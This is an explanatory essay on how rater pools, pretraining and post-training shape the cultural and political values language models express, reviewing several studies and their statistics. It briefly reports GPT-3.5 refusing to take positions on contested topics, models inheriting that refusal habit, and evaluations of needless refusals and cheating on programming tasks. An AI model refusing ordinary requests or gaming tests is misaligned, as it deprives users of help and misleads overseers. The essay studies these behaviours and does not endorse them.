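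In every country, people's choices centred roughly on the balanced answers, with substantial minorities in all four quarters of the map. Americans disagreed with one another about as clearly as people across all five countries did. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of the people had preference scores within the models' range. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

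The results somewhat exaggerate how much more people vary than models do. Each person's score came from a handful of choices per axis, so even people who picked at random would have had scores scattered around the centre, while each model's score was an average over all the requests. The main analysis also left out every case in which somebody preferred Llama's ordinary answer. Neither problem explains why the models' scores clustered in one corner instead of in the middle, where most people's scores were.

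This directly affects preference data. When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one answer expressing survival values 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the candidate answers matter by replacing PRISM's raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closer to one set of values, such as traditional ones. They fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed those values little more often than before. With deliberately varied answers, they expressed the values more than the originals did about 70% to 90% of the time. A pool of only traditionalists could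 therefore have rated PRISM's answers and barely changed the values the model expressed. This is another reason OpenAI's mostly non-Western contractors might have produced a WEIRD-like model, since they too could only rank answers written by models derived from GPT-3.

The team used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can measure how often groups rank two answers differently. They cannot do this with PRISM because each of its conversations involved only one person.

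Limited choices also make reports of agreement harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. For a related dataset, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four ready-made answers to each prompt. Participants could also propose their own criteria for a good answer, which let them ask for something none of the four provided.

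### Who can be reached online

Nearly all these studies recruited people who already use the internet for paid tasks. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, so some countries were represented only by people who had left them.

For the offensiveness study, *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues tried harder to recruit different kinds of people. They capped the share of young adults and ensured that at least 15% of each region's participants were 50 or older. They still accepted only people who reported reading and writing English very well, because the comments were in English. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan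 Africa and in the region around China. People in Accra are unlikely to know American slang better than Americans do, so participants in the regions with lower rates may have been a more select group, or they may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, which would have made them more inclined to guess.

Selection of this kind probably makes populations look more alike than they are. If graduates with good English in Cairo and Chicago have more similar views than Egyptians and Americans in general, a study of such graduates will find a smaller gap than exists between the two countries as a whole. The smaller gap is the relevant one for a company that hires through the same websites, because it shows how little the ratings would change if the company recruited from more countries. It is much weaker evidence of how far the ratings differ from those of the people the pool is supposed to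 represent.

The YouGov survey is the main exception, because it matched its samples on education and region as well as age and gender. It found wide disagreement within every country but covered no country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

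## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers can't tell from a finished model's answers which stage of training produced them, so some test the model before and after post-training. They ask the same questions of the base model and of the assistant its developer built from it, and attribute any difference to post-training. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so that text alone cannot explain the difference.

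In the job-offer example, suppose a base model recommends taking the job half the time and the finished assistant does so 98% of the time. In log-odds, where 0 means even odds, that is a rise from 0 to about 3.9. Under the simple two-answer formula, the rise has two parts:

change in log-odds = change during supervised fine-tuning + ln(raters' odds) / β

Comparing the base model with the assistant measures only the combined effect of training on example answers and training on raters' preferences. With β at 0.1, a rater pool in which 60% favour the job would account for the whole change. Example answers that nearly always recommend the job, followed by raters with no preference, would also account for it. A large change therefore doesn't show that raters had a strong preference.

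The comparison also requires two things that are not easy to guarantee: a base model that has only been pretrained, and a test that measures the same thing in both versions.

### American opinion before and after human feedback

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early comparison of this kind, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option down scores 2/3, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

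The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table shows the scores for the GPT-3 base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
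| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The scores fell for every income group and every political group, meaning that the post-trained model was further from all of them, although people often describe this result as a move towards wealthy liberals. The distance grew least for the wealthy and the liberal. The scores fell mainly because text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, while every real group is divided. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, far higher than among Democrats.

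AI21's post-trained model, like the company's base models, resembled people on low incomes (0.813) more than people on high incomes (0.790). So training on human feedback does not always make a model more like wealthy people, although Santurkar and colleagues warn that one of AI21's supposed base models may already have had some instruction training.

They also noticed that the groups OpenAI's models favoured resembled the contractors in OpenAI's 2022 survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. In a footnote, they declined to conclude that their method had identified the raters, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for the models it sold. The resemblance is weak evidence, since most of the contractors who answered the survey were not American. OpenAI's own staff, who wrote the instructions, probably fit the description of educated, well-off Americans better than the contractors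 outside the US do.

### Base models that do not answer the question

A survey question with lettered options is unusual text for a base model to continue. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the near-random answers they found in base models could account for much of the shift after post-training. The base models had seemed to resemble groups such as moderates and people on low incomes, whose own answers were the most evenly divided among the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, were among the least evenly divided.

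Suppose poorer Americans split evenly on a yes-or-no question and 80% of richer Americans answer yes. A base model that guesses at random will match the poorer group. If post-training then makes it answer yes 99% of the time, it will look more like the richer group. A researcher would report a shift from poor to rich, even though the base model had no opinion. The finding that the post-trained model answers more like the richer group would still be correct. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but reordering only turns a tendency to pick "A" into an even split and does not reveal an opinion.

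Newer base models have the same problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers excluded these answers from their analysis because they could not be interpreted as values.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models near the political centre and their post-trained versions further left, but the base models' positions were very uncertain because their answers were poor. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also found that post-trained models often lean further left, but notes that post-training might be entirely neutral. Incoherent answers add noise, which pulls a measured lean towards zero. If the base model already leaned left but expressed it badly, post-training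 would appear to create a lean when it had only made an existing lean easier to measure.

### Nine open models and seven countries

Ryan and colleagues applied the design to national opinion. They tested nine open models: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built from them, and intermediate versions of three of the chat models, saved after supervised fine-tuning. They used the 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of international poll questions, that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia had all answered. They then measured how much more closely each model's answers matched those of Americans than those of people in each of the other six countries.

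Before post-training, Llama 2 matched Nigerians better than Americans by 2.5 percentage points, while the post-trained Llama 2 Chat matched Americans better by 3.5 points. Americans' lead over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and their lead over Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The other model families changed in similar ways, and all of them switched from matching Nigerians better to matching Americans better. Agreement with Germans, Australians and Brazilians hardly changed relative to agreement with Americans.

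If the models had moved towards American opinion in particular, they should also have become more similar to Americans relative to Germans and Australians. The models moved either towards a group of mostly Western countries or away from Nigeria, Jordan and China, and the difference between two similarity scores does not show which. The starting point is also uncertain, because a base model that was guessing would have seemed closer to Nigerians than to Americans if Nigerians happened to be more evenly divided on these questions. But the models' later lean away from Nigeria, Jordan and China does not depend on where they started.

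Raters hired by the models' own developers cannot explain most of this. Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings, but the other three chat models, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's judgements during preference optimization, and they shifted much as Llama 2 Chat did. Human raters could still have affected these three models indirectly, since OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4. Much of the fine-tuning text also came from OpenAI's models, so that influence could have begun before preference optimization.

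Another test by Ryan and colleagues suggests that training on example answers affected models' performance more than training on preference judgements did. Models had to identify a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to it. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, the almost entirely English dataset, raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference optimization then changed the scores much less. The test measures comprehension rather than values, but it shows that a gap between populations can appear before a model is trained on preference judgements.

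### A reward model with American tastes

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 Reddit questions about countries, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they had the reward model score the same reply with each of 181 countries filled in. They reversed the scores for unflattering questions and ranked the countries by their average position.

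For the 21 countries that the polling company Gallup had asked Americans about, this ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023. Britain, Canada and Japan came near the top and North Korea came last. These correlations are weaker evidence of a specifically American view than they seem, because Germans or Australians might rank the 21 countries in much the same order. The full ranking had a more surprising top three, with Morocco first, the United States second and Slovenia third.

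The Starling chat model did not acquire its reward model's preferences among countries. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again, this time by the probability each language model assigned to the same replies. Models built from the same base model gave very similar rankings, whatever their post-training, and Starling's ranking had little in common with its reward model's. They argue that questions comparing countries rarely came up during preference optimization, so the reward model had little chance to affect Starling's answers to them, and Starling kept the preferences it had learned in pretraining.

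A reward model can therefore have a strong lean that never reaches the assistant. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's contractors in 2022, who seldom rated answers to moral questions. It also means that a model's answers can come from post-training on some subjects and from pretraining on others, so a comparison based on one set of questions shows only where those answers came from.

### Taking sides between countries

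Bladon and Bent (2026) make the boldest claim about the effect of post-training in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models, each from a different company: Meta and Google in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu in China. The models read about disputes between two countries and chose which had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second says the incursion was deliberate.

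Eight countries filled the two roles in all 28 possible pairs, in English, French and Chinese. The researchers reversed the order of the countries to cancel out any preference for the first or second position, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should answer one question with China and the other with its opponent. The main analysis used the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually reversed like this.

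Bladon and Bent scored favour towards China in log-odds, so +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China and +3 about 20 to 1. The six base models other than Zhipu's GLM scored between −0.73 and −0.15 in English. They call this near neutral, which understates the lean at the lower end, since −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Guessing would also be unlikely to make all six models lean the same way. After post-training, the three Western models moved further against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. The table gives the results for the Chinese models.

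| Model | Company | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

After post-training, Qwen's odds in favour of China went from slightly below even to about 18 to 1. The result held when the researchers reworded the question, and it shrank by about half when they told Qwen to be neutral. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. Post-training is unlikely to have mentioned Zhaodong, so Qwen must have connected the name with China through associations it learned in pretraining, and post-training changed how it used them.

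Six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from the maker's home country, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM just stopped leaning against China, and its base model behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training. With only seven companies, coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125). Without GLM, the split is five of six, and the chance rises to more than one in five. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but this result relies heavily on Qwen and Mistral.

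The Western results measure only movement against China, so describing them as movement towards the maker's side is also imprecise. Mistral's post-trained model disfavoured France, Mistral's home country, by 1.46 when asked in English, and favoured it, by 0.45, only when asked in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China, but the average shift was not larger than that of the base models by more than chance would explain.

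Some of the scores reflect only a tiny part of what a model might have written. The test measures the probability a model gives to the letters A and B, and Mistral's base model gave them a combined 0.04%. Its post-trained version gave them 9% in English. Yi often began its answers with a bracket. Until the researchers supplied that bracket, post-training seemed to have moved Yi towards China, which would have meant that all seven models had moved that way.

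When the models wrote a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, six of the seven still leaned the same way as before. But Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices favoured China hardly more often than the opposing country, because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. A user who asked Qwen to reason about a dispute would have seen much less partiality than the +2.91 score suggests.

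A model could also favour China in a border dispute without sharing the moral outlook of people in China. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese companies' models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on moral questionnaires. Alibaba's post-training could have made Qwen favour China while leaving its answers about family and religion fairly American.

### Why post-training does not mean raters

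*It's the Humans, Not the Data* uses "the humans" to mean post-training as a whole, which includes example answers, safety training and company policy as well as ratings. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which of these mattered, or whether any company intended the result. Qwen's shift toward China may have come from Alibaba's raters, from the staff who wrote its example answers, or from a policy written with Chinese regulators in mind. If ratings alone caused the shift, a pool of raters that chose China's side 58% of the time would have been enough, assuming a β of 0.1.

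These comparisons also cannot rule out that post-training brought out a preference the base model already had. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training collection it examined, including the pretraining text, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to 1. A base model can imitate the writers of all these documents. Raters who reward clear, polite and well-informed answers may be selecting one kind of writer's style, and the model could then also express that writer's politics, even if no rater cared about politics.

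*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared models before and after post-training on conflicts between a local custom and a personal wish, such as whether a guest in India should wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards the personal wish, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom. Choosing the custom is not necessarily less Western, since respecting local customs is standard advice for visitors in Western etiquette. But if raters passed on a WEIRD outlook directly, post-training should at least push different models the same way, so the opposite shifts are hard to attribute to one outlook shared by raters everywhere.

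Some developers release a model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure how bias changes from one stage to the next. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The share of biased results was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2% after direct preference optimization. It reached 51.5% after a final stage of training on answers that a computer can check, which doesn't require raters' opinions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used a standard test of stereotypes on a smaller model from the same developer and found almost no change. The score was 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after preference optimization and 0.594 near the end of training. These results suggest that the effect of post-training on bias depends on the model and on what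 researchers measure. Neither test concerned cultural values.

Testing the model after each stage separates the two parts of the sum in the formula. This would be particularly useful for studying values, because *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets the values a model expresses and that ordinary preference optimization rarely changes them. A shift that appears only during preference optimization could still come from the guidelines, the candidate answers or a judging model. Researchers can attribute it to the raters only if they retrain the same starting model with the same requests, candidate answers and instructions, changing only who does the rating.

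## Training experiments on where a model's values come from

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), a study of finished models, reports that models reflect the values of their makers. It suggests that these values more likely come from post-training than from pretraining, because the web is too large and varied for developers to have deliberately manipulated much of the pretraining text. But pretraining text can be skewed without anyone intending it, and the study did not train a model to test its suggestion.

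Three other teams did train models. Christian and colleagues varied the language model that a reward model was built on, Bhatia and colleagues varied the example answers and the preference data, and Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of two groups' opinions in the training data.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

A reward model starts with the associations its underlying language model has learned. Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had each reward model score hundreds of possible one-word answers, and ranked the words by score.

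Psychologists sort many value words into words of agency, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of communion, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a general tendency to score certain words highly. The difference was moderate. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of five and zero for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

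The public reward models were trained on different data, which might have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset the difference between the two starting models.

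Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the team used a method that preserves the original model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its values. A smaller test with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a more worrying result. The Qwen-based reward model leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the Llama-based one persisted at every amount of data the researchers tried.

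Christian and colleagues attribute these differences to pretraining, but their experiment does not isolate its effect. They started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so some of the differences could come from those companies' example answers and raters. They also found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions gave to the words, so pretraining probably accounts for part of the gap. The size of that part is unknown because nobody trained a second set of reward models from the pretrained versions.

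Agency also isn't the same as WEIRDness. It sounds like individualism, which is more common in WEIRD populations, but the researchers did not compare the reward models with people from any country. Psychologists also use the same two dimensions for different purposes, such as showing that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal than men. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so the gap between them cannot reflect a difference between American and foreign outlooks. Gemma leans the same way as Qwen, so Qwen's lean is weak evidence of Chinese collectivism. Scores for moral words don't fit a WEIRD pattern either. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and purity higher. The Llama-based models' lower ranking of purity fits the Western pattern,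 but their higher ranking of authority does not.

The experiment matters for the WEIRD question because it shows that pretraining can also shape the assistant through the reward model. In the penalized optimization formula, pretraining entered only through the starting model, and a weak penalty nearly erased its influence. But a weak penalty magnifies everything in the reward, including any lean the reward model inherited from pretraining. Suppose raters would split evenly on whether the woman should take the job abroad, but the preference data contain little on such questions and the reward model has inherited a difference of 0.2 in favour of going. With β at 0.1, a neutral starting model would come to recommend the job 88% of the time, and an auditor would probably attribute this to the raters rather than to pretraining.

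Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models, so this remains a prediction. Starling's reward model had strong preferences among countries that did not appear in the Starling chat model. Results from one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever also may not carry over to advice about a sick mother.

### Example answers

Bhatia and colleagues followed models throughout post-training. They began with four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and used supervised fine-tuning to train each one on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model.

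At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions adapted from messages that PRISM participants had written, such as whether to stop immigration. The questions covered 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty, religion and family. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and gave a probability for each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. A shift of 0.10 means the average probability of a stance changed by 10 percentage points.

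Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. In each case the model moved towards the most common stance in its training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Qwen moved in the same directions, although a different company had pretrained it on different text.

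Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat answers and found that 62% were refusals and 38% discussed both sides. GPT-3.5 often declined to take a position on contested subjects, and Llama and Qwen learned to do the same by imitating its answers. OpenAI's policies, and whatever its raters had rewarded, thus influenced two other companies' models through a dataset published for general use.

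These results show that example answers can outweigh a base model's existing stance, at least on topics the examples cover. They do not show how much pretraining matters for a model's values in general, a question Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left aside. When they say that fine-tuning "establishes" a model's values, they are comparing it only with the preference optimization that follows.

A result from much larger models points the same way. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly in tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and decisions in ethical dilemmas. Google DeepMind had not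 expected this and cautions that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. None of the tests concerned cultural values, but the result is some evidence that example answers matter in large models as well as in small research models.

### The value gap in preference data

After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic's public set of comparisons and UltraFeedback, which consists of AI feedback. They used three preference optimization methods: PPO, which trains a separate reward model; direct preference optimization (DPO); and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that omits the comparison to the starting model.

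They conclude that these datasets caused "minimal to no" change in the models' values. Their figures for UltraFeedback fit that conclusion less well. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

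A shift of 0.27 is not minimal, and even the 0.18 shift for immigration is larger than the 0.15 shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the researchers present as evidence that example answers matter. The small numbers for DPO also understate its effect, because it made neutral answers 0.10 to 0.13 less likely on every topic and moved much of that probability to opposition. It would be more accurate to say that preference optimization made the models less neutral without reversing their stances. On abortion, both datasets produced fairly small changes, so training on the judgements of Anthropic's mostly American raters did not give the model a distinctly American position.

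Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited change to a low "value gap", their term for the difference between the stances expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers take the same stance, a rater's choice teaches the model little about the issue. The researchers classified the stances of answers in both datasets and found that the two answers in most pairs expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style. This matches the finding by Zhang, Milli and colleagues that a model asked for several answers tends to produce several versions of one outlook.

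To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two existing datasets and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other swapped the labels. The prompts and answers were identical in both versions, so any difference between the resulting models came from the preference labels.

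With DPO, the preference labels strongly affected the model's stance. In the smaller Llama model, fine-tuned on WildChat, DPO raised the probability of supporting abortion by 0.84 when supportive answers were labeled as preferred, and the probability of opposing it by 0.90 when opposing answers were. On immigration, the corresponding increases were 0.53 and 0.46. SimPO had weaker effects, and PPO shifted the same model by at most 0.14 on any topic.

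Bhatia and colleagues suggest that PPO preserves earlier values because it penalizes departures from the starting model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because after fine-tuning on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 and opposition on religion by 0.50. The published tables give identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen versions, so one set is presumably a copying error, but at least one of the models changed substantially. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. These settings were common, so the experiment is a fair guide to what often happens in practice, but it is weak evidence about which method is inherently better at changing a model's values.

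The analysis of the value gap can also miss differences in values. A classifier that sorts answers into support, opposition and neutrality treats every other difference as style. An answer that tells the woman to "do what is right for you" and one that asks what her brothers think could be equally neutral on whether she should take the job. A preference for the first would be recorded as a preference about tone, although it is close to what psychologists mean by individualism.

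### Majorities in the training data

Liu and colleagues studied how the balance of opinion in post-training data affects the model. They took the American poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, 460 in all. They trained on half of these, each in 25 reworded versions, and used the other half to test whether any lean the model picked up spread to new questions.

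For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven versions of the data, varying one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Every model went through supervised fine-tuning first. Some then went through DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and others went through both, in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how well each one matches a target. Earlier stages used evenly balanced data, so only the last stage used skewed data.

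Majorities in the data usually became larger majorities in the models' answers. A Llama model fine-tuned on 60% Democratic answers gave the Democratic answer to 72% of the party questions covered in training. One fine-tuned on 80% graduates' answers gave the graduates' answer to 97% of the education questions. Both figures exclude the few cases where the model gave neither group's answer. The table shows the average amplification, which is how many percentage points further the model's answers were from an even split than the training data was. The averages cover all three models and all three pairs of groups, and the highest possible value is 25.

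| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions, and when they started from models that companies had already post-trained. But it was much weaker than in the theory's extreme case. The DPO runs used a β of 0.1, at which the two-answer formula turns a 60% majority among raters into a 98% chance of the majority's answer. After DPO on a 60% Democratic majority, Llama gave the Democrats' answer on only 75% of covered questions. The two percentages measure different things, but a model trained to the formula's optimum would have given the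 majority's answer almost every time.

Some of the measured amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues counted only a model's most probable answer to each question. A model that reproduced the data perfectly, with a 60% probability for the Democratic answer on every question, would have been scored as giving the Democratic answer 100% of the time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification was lower for every kind of training but did not disappear. The drop was largest for models that were only fine-tuned, which had been the least sure of their answers when the data were close to balanced.

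A more serious problem is that the models answered by giving the number of an option, so they may have learned which numbers to give instead of learning opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but still numbered them from 1 upwards, the effect of the training usually reversed too, so that more Democratic answers in the data led to fewer from the model. Asking for letters instead of numbers also weakened the effect, often severely. A model that had learned to favour gun control should still favour it when the options are reordered. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate a majority in the data, but weaker evidence that it did so by giving the models political or religious values.

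Models amplified the majority view less when they learned to write out reasons before choosing. Their answers then followed the proportions in the data fairly closely, so a 60% majority still made them favor that view, but only by about as much as the data did. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so results from models that answer immediately may overstate how much these assistants amplify the majority view.

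Education, the only one of the three divisions in the WEIRD acronym, spread least to new questions. Across the eleven mixtures, models trained on party opinions averaged 19 to 26 points from an even split on new questions, and those trained on religious opinions averaged about 20. Models trained on graduates' and non-graduates' opinions averaged only 9 to 14 points. Graduates' answers to one question apparently predict their answers to others less well than Democrats' answers do. If that holds for raters, a pool of graduates would mainly affect the model's answers on the subjects they rated, and would be less likely to give it a general "educated" outlook.

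### Removing a lean

A company that finds a political lean in its model will usually try to remove it with further training. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each one again on every mixture of the two parties' opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on data that were between 40% and 60% Democratic was enough to make the model side equally with both parties, whatever its starting point.

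DPO kept much more of the original lean. A strongly Republican model stayed strongly Republican when trained on balanced data, and only a clear Democratic majority in the data brought it back to the middle. Combining DPO and GRPO usually corrected the lean even less. After fine-tuning, DPO and then GRPO, no data mixture could balance 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. If this applies to raters, a company that replaced a skewed rater pool with a representative one, but continued training the same model with DPO, could keep most of the old skew.

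As in the work by Bhatia and colleagues, the training settings could explain part of the difference. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO, and DPO with larger adjustments might also have removed the lean. The practical warning still applies because developers generally use gentler settings for the later stages.

Even a successful correction may leave a model's earlier opinions recoverable. Liu and colleagues took models that had first learned one party's opinions and then the other's, and halved the changes that the last stage of training had made to their weights. Among two-stage Llama models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, 59% of the Democratic answers reverted to Republican ones. Models that had favoured the same party throughout hardly changed. An auditor who tested only the final answers could not have distinguished a model that had always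 leaned Democratic from one that had first learned Republican opinions.

### Leans that pass from model to model

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to a student when the training answers contain no opinions. They used pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of general knowledge, a test of common sense or a set of arithmetic problems. They then trained three smaller models to reproduce these answers.

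The students' opinions moved in their teachers' direction. The effect appeared in the averages for every student model, every set of questions and every pair of groups, even though a teacher's worked solution to an arithmetic problem contains no view on religion or politics. But the effect was small. On the covered questions, the two teachers in a pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in how often they sided with the first group. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, less than a tenth as much.

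The students answered the opinion questions by number, as their teachers had, so part of what they inherited could have been a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Liu and colleagues doubt this because the effect also appeared when the lessons used letters or free text. This rules out students simply copying the teachers' numbers from the lessons, but they could still have inherited a subtler habit along with the teachers' other traits.

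Training a model to imitate ordinary conversations affects its values much more. In the WildChat experiment, Llama's neutrality on immigration moved by 38 points after training on answers that did discuss such subjects. Haslett and colleagues had wondered whether American raters influenced Chinese models through the output of GPT models. These experiments make that explanation plausible if the Chinese companies trained on GPT's answers to questions about values, but much less plausible if they used only its mathematics and code.

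### Neutral base models and inherited values

The experiments appear to conflict. Christian and colleagues found that values from before reward training persist, while Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers set a model's stances. Bladon and Bent found that base models are fairly close to neutral in disputes between countries. If base models are neutral, it is unclear what a reward model could inherit from them.

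Much of the conflict disappears because the studies measured different things. Bladon and Bent tested whether a base model picks one country over another, while Christian and colleagues tested whether Llama and Gemma rank words differently. The two models could rank words differently even if neither favoured any country. A model may show no preference between China and its opponent and still associate greatness more closely with freedom than with love. Such associations can go undetected in a forced choice until later training draws on them, as Qwen's preference for the invented country of Zhaodong suggests.

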